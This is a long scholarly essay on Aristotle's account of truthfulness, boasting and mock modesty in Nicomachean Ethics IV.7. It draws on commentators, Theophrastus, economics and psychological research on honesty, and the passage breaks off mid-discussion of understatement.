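# Aristotle's truthful person, the boaster and the mock-modest

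## What kind of virtue is Aristotle describing?

Truthfulness is one of the virtues of character in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* (*Ἠθικὰ Νικομάχεια*, translated 1908), a treatise from about 350 BCE on what a good human life consists of. A person with this virtue presents his qualities as they are, both in how he lives and in what he says. Aristotle places him between the boaster, who claims too much, and the mock-modest person, who claims too little. The discussion fills Book IV, chapter 7, which is about fifty lines of Greek. Scholars cite it as 1127a13–b32, using the page, column and line numbers of the 1831 Berlin edition.

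Anyone who opens the treatise at that chapter meets terms that Aristotle explained two books earlier, and the argument leans on them.

### State, choice and mean

Book II of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens by distinguishing intellectual virtue, which grows mainly through teaching, from virtue of character, which comes from habit. Aristotle derives the Greek name for virtue of character, *ēthikē*, from *ethos*, the word for habit. He argues that no virtue of character arises in us by nature, because nothing natural can form a habit contrary to its nature. A stone naturally moves downwards, and nobody can train it to move upwards by throwing it into the air. People can acquire good or bad habits that nature has not given them.

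Courage is the easiest case to follow. In F. H. Peters's translation of *Book 2*, published by Standard Ebooks, we become courageous by getting used to facing danger, and once we are courageous we are best able to face it. The first brave acts help to produce the virtue, and later ones come from it. The practice develops a *hexis*, or state of character, which is a settled disposition to feel, choose and act in a certain way. Aristotle judges whether the state has formed by the pleasure or pain that goes with the act. A man who stands his ground gladly, or at least without distress, is brave, but one who is pained by doing so is still a coward.

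Aristotle gives his full definition of virtue in chapter 6 of *Book 2*. Virtue is "a state of character concerned with choice, lying in the mean relative to us", and reason determines this mean in the way a person of practical wisdom would.

Choice (*prohairesis*) is the deliberate purpose behind an act. Suppose two soldiers hold the line, one because he judges it right and the other because he fears his officer. Their acts look the same, but their choices differ, and only the first soldier shows courage. The *Magna Moralia*, a shorter ethical treatise traditionally attributed to Aristotle, though scholars doubt he wrote it, likewise says that the brave man acts because he thinks it right, whether or not anyone is present. In the chapter on truthfulness, Aristotle holds that choice, not capacity, makes a man a boaster.

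The mean is the right condition between an excess and a deficiency. A coward fears too much and a rash man too little, and courage lies between them. The mean is "relative to us", so how much fear is right depends on the danger, how close it is, what facing it would achieve and who has to face it. No single midpoint suits everybody. Courage does not require an absence of fear. The *Magna Moralia* points out that if fearlessness were enough for courage, a stone would be brave. Keeping calm about a danger ten years off is not courage either.

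Aristotle says in Book 2 that there are many ways to miss the mean and only one way to hit it, so the mean is not a matter of taste. Truthfulness seems to fit this remark well, because a person can misdescribe himself in many ways but describe himself correctly in only one. It fits the rest of Aristotle's scheme less obviously, since accuracy does not look like an intermediate amount of anything.

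### A virtue for ordinary company

Aristotle spends the first part of Book IV on virtues that concern money, honour and anger. He then turns to three that people exercise in each other's company. Friendliness, in chapter 6, lies between obsequiousness and quarrelsomeness. Truthfulness follows in chapter 7. Ready wit, in chapter 8, lies between the buffoon, who will do anything for a laugh, and the boor, who can neither make a joke nor take one. At 1128b4–9, Aristotle says that all three concern an exchange of words and deeds. He adds that one concerns truth and the other two concern pleasantness, wit in joking and friendliness in the rest of social life.

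Commentators have mostly passed over these three virtues, a neglect that Vaccarezza (2012) sets out to correct in *Aristotele e le virtù sociali, EN IV, 1126b 10-1128b 9*. She takes from the scholar Terence Irwin both the label "social virtues" and the idea that these virtues govern the informal dealings that justice, friendship and the other major virtues leave unregulated. She also reports a remark by the ancient commentator Aspasius that a person can exercise the other virtues towards himself, but these three exist only in the communication of words and deeds. A person can be temperate alone, for example, but needs someone to present himself to in order to be truthful in this chapter's sense.

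The division between truth and pleasantness occurs in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, both at the end of chapter 8 and in a passage in Book II. Vaccarezza, who attributes it to the ancient commentators, is mistaken in denying this.

### The three characters

Aristotle introduces the definitions (1127a20–26) with "is thought to be", so he is starting from what people commonly suppose and will refine it as he goes.

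The boaster (*alazōn*) lays claim to "the things that bring glory" although he lacks them, or exaggerates the ones he does have. The mock-modest person (*eirōn*) tends "to disclaim what he has or belittle it". The truthful person (*alētheutikos*) stands between them. He is "truthful both in life and in word" and admits to what he has, "neither more nor less".

All three definitions concern what a person claims about himself, and do not yet cover a man who lies about the price of corn. The boaster claims *endoxa*, the things that people hold in esteem, so a false claim to a quality that nobody admires would not be boasting on this definition. The claims need not be verbal. Aristotle says he will discuss people who pursue truth or falsehood in words, in deeds and in the pretensions they put forward, which means a man could overstate himself through his clothes or way of living without saying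 anything false.

Aristotle also calls the truthful person *authekastos*, a word whose meaning is disputed. It combines the Greek for "itself" and "each". Ross translates it as "one who calls a thing by its own name", and Vaccarezza lists Burnet, Irwin, Crisp, Dirlmeier and Natali as reading it in much the same way, as a word for a plain speaker in general, who says of each thing that it is what it is. Stewart, Rowe, and Gauthier and Jolif take it to mean a person who is himself, without a false front. The choice makes little difference to the chapter, since Aristotle immediately explains that he means someone truthful in life and word about what belongs to him. Gauthier and Jolif found the word used unfavourably in Ariston of Ceos, a later philosopher, for a man so content to be himself that the trait has become monstrous.

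Aristotle's first audience would have known the two faulty characters from the theatre. In Greek comedy the *alazōn* was a stock impostor who makes himself out to be greater than he is, and the braggart soldier of later Roman plays descends from him. His opponent was the *eirōn*, a dissembler who brings the impostor down by playing down his own powers. In Aristophanes' *Frogs*, for example, the god Dionysus claims to have sunk twelve or thirteen enemy ships, and his slave Xanthias adds, "Then I woke up." The buffoon, who carries joking too far in Aristotle's next chapter, was also a comic type. Aristotle does not mention the stage in chapter 7, and his two characters are more than stage types, because he asks what settled state and purpose lie behind their behaviour. But the comic background helps explain why the understating figure already has some charm when he enters the chapter.

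The English word "irony" comes from *eirōneia*, the *eirōn*'s vice, but it can mislead as a translation. Peters's version of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes people who "employ irony in moderation", where Ross has them use understatement. Irony in the modern sense is a gap between what a speaker's words appear to mean and what he means by them. In this chapter, *eirōneia* means denying or belittling good qualities that one has, with Socrates as the famous example, so "mock modesty" is a closer translation.

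### A virtue without a name

Aristotle begins the chapter by saying that the mean opposed to boasting "also is without a name", like the friendliness discussed in the previous chapter. Greek had familiar words for the two vices but no settled word for the state between them.

Vaccarezza, following the German scholar Paul Wilpert, notes that Greek had an obvious candidate for a name in *alēthēs*, which had meant "open" or "true" since Hesiod. The word was probably too broad, since it covers true statements, true reports and honest witnesses, and so does not single out the person who is accurate about himself. Vaccarezza points to the number of terms Aristotle tries instead, among them *authekastos*, *philalēthēs* (lover of truth) and *alētheutikos*, and suggests he felt the lack of a proper one.

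At the end of the chapter on friendliness, Aristotle remarks that the two extremes seem to be opposed to each other because the mean between them has no name. The same could easily happen with boasting and mock modesty. If those are the only words available, a man who wants to avoid one may suppose that the other is his only alternative.

Aristotle gives two reasons for going through states like these one at a time. We will know the facts about character better, and we will be readier to believe that the virtues are means once we see that this holds in every case. The second reason is an argument by induction. He stated the doctrine of the mean in general terms in Book II, and each virtue he examines afterwards could turn out to be a counterexample.

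Aristotle does not say why the nameless virtues should count for much in confirming the doctrine of the mean, but one possible reason is that they show the doctrine does not depend on Greek vocabulary. If it worked only where Greek already had names for the virtue and both vices, a sceptic could say that Aristotle had merely discovered a pattern in the language. Greek had names for the two vices opposed to truthfulness but none for the virtue. The doctrine implies that there is a praiseworthy state between those vices, and people do admire the man Aristotle describes as having it. This gives the doctrine only modest support, since Aristotle was looking for a mean when he found this one. A reader who thinks that truthfulness is simply a matter of getting the facts right can also accept the whole description of the man and still deny that he occupies a middle.

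### The shorter versions

Three other passages cover the same ground more briefly, and they disagree about what sort of thing truthfulness is.

The first passage a reader meets is a few lines in *Nicomachean Ethics* II.7, where Aristotle outlines the virtues. He complains there too that most of them lack names, but he proposes to coin some for clarity, and calls the middle person truthful and the mean truthfulness. He treats both vices as pretence, which is boasting when it exaggerates and mock modesty when it understates. He does not discuss motives, say which vice is worse, or mention Socrates in this outline.

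The version in *Magna Moralia* I.32 is just as short, and its one real addition is knowledge. Its boaster pretends to have more than he has "or to know what he does not know", and its self-depreciator tries to hide what he knows. The truthful man says that he has and knows what he actually has and knows. In Book IV of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, knowledge appears only in examples, such as the man who poses as a sage or a physician. But the *Magna Moralia* confines truthfulness to words ("but not with all words", without specifying which) and so loses the idea that a person can be truthful or false in how he lives.

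*Eudemian Ethics* III.7, from the other major ethical treatise under Aristotle's name, describes the mock-modest man as one who *knowingly* speaks falsely to his own discredit. It calls the truthful man a lover of truth and gives him the Homeric epithet "sagacious", while it calls the other two lovers of falsehood. But Aristotle says that none of the six middle states in the chapter, including truthfulness, is a virtue, and that their opposites are not vices, because they are feelings and do not involve choice. Since they are natural, they contribute to the natural virtues, the raw tendencies that become full virtue only when joined with thought. Truthfulness contributes to wisdom. This does not contradict the word "knowingly", since a man can impulsively say something he knows to be false, without having deliberated.

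The *Magna Moralia* leaves open whether these states are virtues, calling that "another question". It affirms only that they are means, on the ground that people praise those who live by them. Vaccarezza goes further than the text in writing that it also denies that they are virtues.

The *Nicomachean Ethics* is the only one of the three treatises to treat truthfulness as a full virtue. In it Aristotle traces the truthful man's honesty to his *hexis*, or state of character, and says that a boaster is a boaster by choice and state of character. The Eudemian classification left out both. Shame is the only one of the six Eudemian traits that he excludes here as well. Two chapters later he says that it is not a virtue, because it is more like a feeling than a state, and the *Eudemian Ethics* gives nearly the same reason for excluding all six. Whether he changed his mind in this direction depends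 on which treatise he wrote first. Vaccarezza takes the *Nicomachean Ethics* to be the later and more complete work, as Jaeger and Ross did, while Anthony Kenny is among those who give priority to the *Eudemian*. Some readers think that Aristotle was wrong to count truthfulness as a virtue, whichever came first. W. W. Fortenbaugh argued in 1968 that friendliness, truthfulness and wit are traits of character but not properly virtues.

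## What makes someone truthful in Aristotle's sense?

Suppose an Athenian who has never fought buys a dented shield and hangs it by his front door. His guests take him for a veteran, as he intended, and when they ask about the shield he changes the subject. He says nothing false, but by Aristotle's definition he is boasting, because he lays claim to courage and service that people esteem and that he does not have.

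Aristotle calls the truthful person truthful in life as well as in word because people can make false claims about themselves through what they do. A man who buys a shield and hangs it up to impress his guests misleads them about himself. If he had inherited it from an uncle and hung it up because he liked it, a guest might draw the same wrong conclusion, but he would have claimed nothing. Aristotle's word for what people put forward about themselves is *prospoiēma*, a pretension, and only the man who bought the shield to impress has one. The case is harder if the nephew notices the mistake and starts to enjoy it. Aristotle does not discuss this, but a man who acknowledges what he has, "neither more nor less", would presumably correct his guests.

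Conduct can be truthful in the same way. A flute-player who accepts the engagements he can manage and turns down the ones he cannot is being truthful about his skill, even if he never describes it.

### Why look where nothing is at stake?

Aristotle says that people can tell the truth, boast or belittle themselves with or without a further aim, such as money, and that a man with no such aim shows his character in what he says, what he does and how he lives (1127a26–28). A merchant who tells his customers exactly how much experience he has may do it because he loves the truth, or because a reputation for honesty brings in trade. We can't tell which by watching him at his stall. If he is just as exact about his skill at dice when talking to a stranger he will never meet again, trade cannot be the reason, and his character is a much better explanation.

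Aristotle excludes from this discussion the man who keeps faith in his agreements, and anything else that pertains to justice and injustice, "for this would belong to another virtue". Ross's "agreements" translates the Greek noun *homologiai*, which the English version titled *Of Truthfulness* renders as "matters of business". The noun comes from a verb meaning to acknowledge or agree, which Aristotle used a few lines earlier for the truthful man's acknowledging what he has. A Greek reader could easily have confused the man who admits his debts with the man who admits his abilities, which may be one reason Aristotle distinguishes them.

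Aristotle's separation of truthfulness from honesty in agreements makes sense. If a man borrows a hundred drachmas and swears that he borrowed fifty, he has lied, but the main wrong is that his creditor has lost fifty drachmas. That is a matter for justice, the subject of Book V. If he repays in full, he may be acting from fairness or fear of the courts, so his honesty reveals little about whether he cares for truth. Aristotle says only that another virtue covers such cases, but it follows from his remark about ulterior objects that they are also poor evidence of a love of truth.

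In *Lessons from Aristotle about Truthfulness*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Alexander Bearden concludes that the virtue concerns how people display their qualities in public and has nothing to do with deal-making or keeping promises. He also calls it "more fundamental" than those, whereas Aristotle says only that it is different. Bearden cites the scholar Sarah Broadie's observation that Aristotle invented the word for the truthful man. That would fit a virtue that Greek speakers had not clearly distinguished from honest dealing.

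The boundary between boasting and injustice is not sharp. One of Aristotle's own boasters poses as a physician for money, and his patients surely have a complaint in justice too. So Aristotle must allow that boasting can be unjust. He seems to mean that the injustice, where there is one, is not what makes it boasting.

### Falsehood in itself

Aristotle praises the truthful person and blames the boaster and the mock-modest because, in Ross's translation, "falsehood is in itself mean and culpable, and truth noble and worthy of praise" (1127a28–30). "Mean" here translates *phaulon*, bad or low, and is unrelated to the doctrine of the mean. *Genuineness*, a modernised English version, has "base". The sentence does not mention claims about oneself, which leaves some doubt about whether the virtue covers other truths as well.

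Out of context, it could pass for an absolute ban on lying. Jeffrey Brower, in *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*, attributes such a ban to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and places most moral philosophers from Augustine to Kant in the same tradition. A philosopher who accepts the ban must say it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is hiding.

When Aristotle calls falsehood bad "in itself" (*kath' hauto*), he probably means "leaving aside whatever a person hopes to get by it", since the phrase comes directly after a sentence about acting with and without an object. On this reading, falsehood always counts against an action, but this leaves open whether something else could outweigh it.

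In Book II, Aristotle says that some actions, such as adultery, theft and murder, are always wrong. Their names already imply badness, and nobody can do them rightly by choosing the right time or manner. He does not mention lying there. He is only giving examples, so the omission does not prove much, but lying would have been an obvious example to include if he had thought every lie wrong in that way.

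According to Pinsent (2013), in *The Non-Aristotelian Virtue of Truth from the Second-Person Perspective*, the Aquinas scholar Kevin Flannery treats the sentence as the core principle that specifies both the act of truth-telling and the virtue. Flannery could be right even if Aristotle is not forbidding every lie. A person can live by the principle that falsehood is ugly and still decide to lie to the murderer, while regarding that lie as ugly.

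Even if every lie is wrong, a single lie does not end a man's truthfulness if that truthfulness comes from habit. Pinsent quotes Aquinas as holding that no single act destroys a virtue acquired by practice, though Aquinas thought that one mortal sin destroys the virtues that God gives directly. A truthful man who lies once about his age has done something blameworthy, but on Aristotle's account he still has his settled disposition to tell the truth.

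### From small matters to great ones

Aristotle says that a man who is truthful where nothing is at stake would seem to be *epieikēs*. Ross translates this as "equitable", which suggests a connection with law and fairness. The Greek word can also simply mean "good" or "decent", and Ross himself renders it "good" in the next two chapters. *Of Truthfulness* has "a good man" here, which suits the context better because Aristotle has just set aside matters of justice.

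He then gives an argument for thinking the man good (1127b3–7). Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. The lover of truth is truthful about himself where nothing is at stake.
2. He has nothing to gain there by telling the truth, so he must be avoiding falsehood for its own sake.
3. Where something is at stake, falsehood is also shameful, for example because it may cheat or harm someone.
4. A person who avoids a thing for its own sake will avoid it all the more when he has a further reason to.
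5. So the lover of truth will be even more truthful where something is at stake.

Aristotle states the beginning and end of the argument, and compresses the middle into the remark that someone who already avoided falsehood "for its own sake" will surely avoid it when it is shameful. The third step is an interpretation, since Aristotle does not say that shame comes in only when the stakes rise. But if higher stakes added nothing new, he could conclude only that the man will be as truthful in great matters as in small ones, and he says the man will be "still more" truthful.

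But higher stakes also bring temptations. Suppose someone at a drinking party asks a man how many ships he has commanded, and he cheerfully answers "none". A year later he is a candidate in the Athenian election for generals, and a voter asks him the same question. A lie would now be much worse, since the city could lose a fleet by it, but it would also get him something he badly wants. Aristotle's argument includes only the new reason against lying. Perhaps the man told the truth at the party only because a lie was not worth the trouble, in which case his honesty there is no guide to what he will tell the voters.

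Aristotle can reply that his premise concerns only the *philalēthēs*, the lover of truth, who avoids falsehood for its own sake, and not everyone who has been truthful about trifles. The argument therefore does not apply to a man who told the truth at a party only because he did not bother to lie.

This reply is fair, but part of the difficulty remains, because people can value a thing for its own sake without valuing it very much. Many people like a tidy desk for its own sake but stop tidying it in a busy week. Aristotle needs the love of truth to be strong enough to last through an election, but the five steps don't guarantee that it is.

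Aristotle's general account of virtue supports this more strongly, because it holds that a virtuous person acts well gladly, or at least without distress. At the end of Book IV he says that continence, the condition of someone who wants to do wrong but holds himself back, is not a virtue but "a mixed sort of state". A candidate who longs to say "twenty ships" but stops himself is continent, whereas the lover of truth has little or no such struggle.

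With that added, the conclusion follows, but the description of the man already contains most of it. The description is also hard to apply, because an observer cannot tell a lover of truth from a man who could not be bothered to lie. Small matters are more useful for ruling people out. Someone who regularly lies about himself with nothing to gain plainly does not avoid falsehood for its own sake, but regularly telling the truth in such cases does not show that someone does.

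Accuracy about one's dice-playing looks like a very minor accomplishment, but Aristotle's argument still gives a reason to see it as part of a good man's character. In the next line he adds that this man tends to understate the truth about himself, which is odd to say of someone who claims neither more nor less than he has.

### Does honesty carry over from one situation to another?

Most people expect honesty to carry over from one situation to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* points out that a woman who tells her friends the truth but consistently lies to her parents and teachers would not normally count as honest. For about a century, psychologists have been testing whether people meet this expectation.

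The best-known evidence comes from American schoolchildren. Hartshorne, May and colleagues (1928), of the Character Education Inquiry at Columbia University's Teachers College, devoted the first part of *Studies in the nature of character* to deceit. Mark May had already tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, and Time's *Cheater Children* reported that 3% of them cheated even when teachers watched closely. Cheaters took their chance when teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

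In the larger study, as summarised by Croom (2014) in *Vindicating virtue*, researchers gave 33 behavioural tests of honesty, self-control and altruism to 10,865 children aged 8 to 16 in 23 communities. The tests took place in the classroom, at home, at play and in athletics. If the children had general traits of character, a child who behaved well on one test should usually have behaved well on the others. But the average correlation between any two tests was about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A child's result on one test therefore accounted for only about 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in results on another.

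Philosophers known as situationists, chiefly Gilbert Harman and John Doris, use results like this against Aristotle. They argue that circumstances explain most of what people do and that broad traits such as honesty explain little. Croom, who thinks this argument fails, quotes Jesse Prinz's version of it. Prinz says that a person who does not steal may still cheat, so labels like "honest" and "dishonest" do not apply broadly.

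A correlation of 0.20 between single tests is compatible with a real general tendency, because one test is a small sample of anybody's behaviour. Psychologists use the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the effect of averaging over more tests. If single tests correlate at *r*, two comparable sets of *k* tests should correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.20 and ten tests in each set, this comes to about 0.71, so a child's average over ten tests would predict his average over another ten fairly well. This supports the case for character traits in general, but it doesn't much support Aristotle's account of the lover of truth, who is supposed to be reliable on particular occasions, especially the important ones, and not just honest on average.

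*Profiling nursing students’ dishonest behaviour*, from 2022, comes closer to Aristotle's step from small matters to great ones. It reports a correlation of 0.393 among 446 students between dishonesty in the classroom and dishonesty in the clinic, where it may harm patients. This is higher than the 1928 average, but many students could still have been more dishonest in one place than in the other. The correlation is also between overall questionnaire scores. Most of the correlations between particular kinds of classroom dishonesty and particular kinds of dishonesty in the clinic were below 0.3.

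Personality research on honesty has produced mixed results. Some psychologists measure a trait called Honesty-Humility, and *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating* (2022) cites earlier research in which people who scored low on it behaved more dishonestly. But in the experiment described in *Memory‐Based Deception Detection* (2018), 75% of the participants cheated, and the cheaters did not differ significantly from the fair players on this trait. The experimenters attributed the high rate to the situation they had created. Both findings can be right, since a strong enough temptation may make differences of character hard to detect.

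Much of this research is about things that Aristotle assigned to justice. Stealing from a clinic involves no false claim about oneself, though cheating in an examination partly does, since a pupil who copies his answers gives a false account of what he knows. In *How often do you cheat?*, Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer (2024) came nearer to Aristotle's subject by comparing 63 people's reports of their own performance with their actual performance at spotting differences, throwing, and a test of strength. People who scored higher on social desirability, roughly the wish to appear in a good light, misreported their results by more.

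These results bear on how many people resemble the lover of truth, not on whether the ideal is coherent, and Aristotle did not expect there to be many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) calls this the "rarity" response and says it is perhaps the one Aristotle's defenders use most widely. It cites a passage near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle says that most people "avoid what is base because of the penalties, not because it is disgraceful". The small-stakes argument rules out this motive for the lover of truth, since he avoids falsehood as shameful even where there is no penalty. Doris admits that the experiments leave room for a few virtuous people.

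A drawback of the rarity response is that, if hardly anyone loves truth in this way, a person deciding whom to trust with a fleet cannot learn much from how the candidates talk over dinner. Boasters and mock-modest people in Aristotle's strict sense might be rare too, because he also regards those conditions as settled states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 2002 Doris was making a practical version of the complaint, that an ethics of virtue has little relevance to people who lack such traits. An Aristotelian can answer that people who lack a virtue are the ones who need to practise it, and that chances to be accurate about oneself in small things come up every day.

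## Why is boasting the worse vice, and what does the motive change?

Aristotle blames the boaster more than the mock-modest person, both when he introduces the two vices and in the chapter's last line, where he opposes the boaster to the truthful man, "for he is the worse character". That is hardly an argument, but two chapters earlier he gives reasons for ranking two faults of temper in the same way. Too much anger is more opposed to good temper than too little, because it is more common and because harsh people are worse to live with. The second reason easily applies to boasting, since he says in the chapter on truthfulness that exaggerations are wearisome. He doesn't claim there that boasting is more common than mock modesty, though he may well have thought so.

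Aristotle also appeals to motive when he says that mock-modest people seem more attractive than boasters, because others suppose that the mock-modest speak to avoid display and not for gain. This counts against boasters only if they speak for gain, and some don't.

### Three motives for the same boast

Suppose a man who never competed at Olympia says he won the wrestling there. He may say it because he enjoys saying it, wants to be admired, or wants paying pupils. The falsehood is the same, but Aristotle (1127b9–13) judges the man differently in each case.

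Aristotle says that a man who boasts with no further object is contemptible, since otherwise he wouldn't enjoy falsehood, but that he seems "futile rather than bad". This is milder than the chapter so far would suggest. Aristotle has said that people show their character when they act without an ulterior object, so this man ought to be the purest kind of boaster. Perhaps his character is just silly, since he likes falsehood but isn't trying to get anything from anyone.

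*The Characters of Theophrastus*, a set of thirty short sketches by Aristotle's pupil, describes a gossip who invents news of a great battle and credits it to informants nobody can trace. In a closing comment, which R. C. Jebb's translation brackets as doubtful, the writer wonders what such men are after, noting that some have lost their cloaks while drawing a crowd at the baths and others have lost lawsuits by default while they were in the Stoa recounting imaginary victories. The gossip is not strictly a boaster, because his inventions are mostly about other people, but his example helps explain why Aristotle would use a word like "futile", since the liar mainly harms himself.

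A man who boasts for reputation or honour is "not very much to be blamed". The Greek adds *hōs ho alazōn*, "as the boaster", which translators read in different ways. Ross has "(for a boaster)", meaning that the man is not much to blame by the standard of boasters. Another version, which puts the words in brackets, takes them as a contrast, meaning that he is not much to blame in the way that the boaster is. The contrast would suggest that someone who boasts for honour is not really a boaster, which fits poorly with the next few lines, where Aristotle describes what people who boast for reputation claim. On either reading, boasting for honour is less bad than boasting for money.

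Aristotle calls the man who boasts for money, or for things that lead to money, "an uglier character". Such things would include an introduction to a rich family who might hire the false champion to train their sons. Aristotle's word, *aschēmonesteros*, means "more unseemly", and he does not mention any harm to the sons.

### Choice and capacity

In the middle of his account of motives, Aristotle says that choice, not capacity, makes someone a boaster, because a man is a boaster through his state of character. A retired actor with broad shoulders and a stock of stories could pass for an Olympic champion, but he is not a boaster if he never chooses to.

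Aristotle draws the same contrast in the first chapter of his *Rhetoric* (1355b17–21), where choice distinguishes the sophist from the rhetorician. Garver (1993), in *Deception in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, explains it by distinguishing two sorts of power. Heat can only heat, but medical knowledge can produce sickness as well as health, so the doctor has to choose which to produce. When a doctor poisons someone, people usually blame the doctor, not medicine. A skilled speaker can likewise argue for either side. On Garver's reading, the rhetorician and the sophist do the same thing when they speak, and differ only in their motives and purposes.

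Aristotle notes that Greek speakers use the word "rhetorician" both for the speaker who has the knowledge and for the one with the purpose, which obscures this difference in rhetoric. In dialectic, which is argument by question and answer, they have a separate word, "sophist", for the person with the purpose. They also have a separate word for the boaster. He and the truthful man share the ordinary ability to describe themselves, truly or falsely.

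The remark about choice also helps explain why the motive matters. If boasting consists in a choice and not only in saying false words, then the false champion's reason for lying is part of his character and affects how bad he is. Aristotle adds that liars also differ in motive, since some enjoy the lie itself and others want reputation or gain.

This creates a difficulty that Aristotle does not address. In Book V he says that a man who commits adultery to make money is unjust rather than self-indulgent, because his motive is gain. By the same reasoning, a man who poses as a champion to collect fees would be unjust rather than boastful, yet Aristotle plainly counts him as a boaster. He may be thinking of someone who regularly gets money by pretending, and who poses as a champion where another greedy man would use false weights. Such a man could be both unjust and boastful.

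Boastfulness and truthfulness are settled states, so a man does not become a boaster by boasting once or stop being truthful by lying once. Aristotle says in Book V that a man can likewise steal without being a thief. A harder case is someone who spends months planning one false claim to win a post and never makes another. He chose to make the claim, but Aristotle also requires a state of character, so strictly he is not a boaster either, though he deserves blame for the claim.

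### Why pretend to be a doctor?

People who boast for reputation claim qualities that bring praise or congratulation, such as courage or great wealth. Aristotle says that people who boast for gain claim qualities that benefit their neighbours and whose absence is hard to detect, such as those of a seer, a sage or a doctor (1127b17–22).

An impostor might arrive in a town and say that he can cure fevers. Sick people will pay to be well, so the first condition holds. If nine in ten people with this fever recover without help, and a real doctor raises that to nineteen in twenty, then out of twenty patients the impostor can expect eighteen to recover and the doctor nineteen. A patient who first thought there was a 50% chance that the man was a real doctor, and who then recovers, should raise that only to about 51%. If a patient dies, the impostor can tell the family that they sent for him too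 late.

A boast is likely to earn money only if other people value what is claimed and cannot easily disprove it. Neighbours enjoy flute-playing and will pay for it, but they would expose a false flute-player as soon as he played. A man can claim descent from Heracles with little fear of disproof, but his ancestry is no use to anyone else, so the claim is better suited to winning honour than fees. Aristotle thinks the two conditions together explain why most people who boast claim skills like the doctor's.

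Economists describe a similar situation with the term "credence good", which Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, whereas he can judge a cloak before he buys it and a wine once he has drunk it. Medical treatment is a standard example, because a patient who gets better often cannot tell whether the treatment was the cause.

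The economists' idea covers more than Aristotle's impostors. A competent doctor may sell a healthy man an expensive treatment he does not need, and the patient may never know. That doctor is a cheat, but he has the skill he claims, so he is not boasting about it. The idea also fits Aristotle's other two examples, the seer and the sage, less neatly. A prediction of rain tomorrow is easy to check, so a false seer does better with vague or distant prophecies. A seer who sincerely believes in his visions is a different problem, since he is not pretending. The sage is probably the safest of the three from exposure, because people may not agree on any result that would show him to be wise.

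### Theophrastus's boastful man

Aristotle does little more than name these professions. Danzig (2024) observes in *Socrates the Eutrapelos* that Aristotle gives few examples of the social virtues, and that Theophrastus went further in describing vicious characters.

The boastful man is number 23 in the *Characters*. He stands on the pier telling foreigners how much money he has at sea, while sending his slave to the bank, where he has one drachma. He tells a fellow traveller that he campaigned with Alexander and brought home jewelled cups, although he has never left Attica. He claims he gave the poor more than five talents during a famine. Then he gets a stranger to lay out counters and add up the gifts, supplies plausible names for the recipients, and arrives at ten talents, which is 60,000 drachmas. He pretends to be shopping for the best horses. He asks to see two talents' worth of fabrics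 and scolds his slave for coming out without any gold. He rents his house, but says it is the family home and that he means to sell it because it is too small for his parties.

The scenes with the horses and the fabrics illustrate Aristotle's point that people can make false claims in deeds as well as words. But Theophrastus defines boasting as "a certain pretending about goods which don’t exist", in the translation given in Sententiae Antiquae's *Signs that Someone’s A Fraud*. This definition omits Aristotle's requirement that people esteem the quality, and it does not mention exaggerating a quality that one really has. Theophrastus also says nothing about choice or motive, and he does not rank boasters.

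Theophrastus's sketch shows that a boaster can avoid detection by choosing his listeners. Aristotle mentions the difficulty of detection only in connection with gain, and attributes it to the kind of quality the boaster claims. Wealth is not especially hard to check, since the neighbours probably know who owns the house, so Theophrastus's man boasts to foreigners, to a companion on the road, to strangers sitting near him, and to people who don't know that he rents. Someone who only wants admiration also has to avoid being caught, and he can do so with almost any quality if he picks the right audience.

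This man may want more than admiration. He never asks anyone for money, but a reputation for lending large sums might bring him deposits from the foreigners on the pier. If he hoped for that, he would be boasting for something that leads to money, even though his words would be the same.

### Does boasting for honour do less harm?

Aristotle's ranking of the motives looks right in typical cases. A false doctor takes a sick man's money and may keep him away from a real doctor, while the man boasting on the pier only wastes a foreigner's afternoon. Thomas Aquinas supports the ranking in *Boasting*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, because boasting for money seems to involve deceiving and damaging one's neighbour. He allows, though, that some gain harms nobody.

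But a harmless motive can go with a harmful claim. Theophrastus describes an officious man who means well when he offers to show people the path, but then cannot find it himself. If someone made the same offer to a company of soldiers to win their admiration, he could get them killed without making any money. On the other hand, an innkeeper who falsely says he once cooked for a king may serve good dinners at ordinary prices, so his guests lose very little.

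The harm a boast does depends mainly on how far people rely on it and what they risk by relying on it. Boasting for money tends to do more harm because the boaster has to claim something that other people will use, and because they are slow to discover that he lacks it. But a man who poses as a doctor to become famous is as dangerous to his patients as one who does it for their fees.

Boasting for honour can also harm people who deserve it. If a city reserves the front seats in its theatre for men who fought well, a man who lies about his war record takes a seat from someone who earned it.

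Aristotle could accept all of this, because he does not say that he is ranking boasters by the damage they do. He has already assigned matters of justice to another virtue, and "unseemly" describes how conduct looks. He may be lenient towards the man who wants honour because he thinks honour is a better aim than money. In Book I he says that people seem to pursue honour to assure themselves that they are good. The false champion would then at least care about being good, while the false doctor might not.

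This is a weak defence of him. The doctor gets the drachmas he wanted, but the champion cannot get much assurance from praise for a victory he knows he never won. He is less greedy than the doctor but no more truthful about himself. Aristotle deals with greed, a fault about money, under other virtues. If greed is what makes the doctor worse, then we learn little about whether claiming too much is worse than claiming too little from the fact that mock-modest people do not seem to be after gain. Aristotle's other reason, that exaggerations are wearisome, does not depend on what the boaster wants.

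## If truth is the mean, why does the truthful person lean towards understatement?

Aristotle says that the truthful person admits to what he has, "neither more nor less", but a little later says that he "inclines rather to understate the truth" (1127b7–9). Belittling what one has is the mock-modest person's vice, so the truthful person seems to share that vice slightly. Near the end of the chapter Aristotle adds that people who use mock modesty in moderation seem attractive (1127b29–31).

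The remark about moderate mock modesty is fairly easy to explain. Aristotle says only that moderately mock-modest people *seem* attractive, and a person can be charming and still have a fault. He has already said that both kinds of untruthful people deserve blame, and he doesn't take it back.

The lean towards understatement is harder to explain, because Aristotle attributes it to the man he has just praised. In the Greek, this man leans away from the truth towards the less, or towards less than the truth, depending on how one construes the words. That counts against reading Aristotle as saying only that the man talks little about himself. Ross and *Of Truthfulness* both translate the phrase as understatement.

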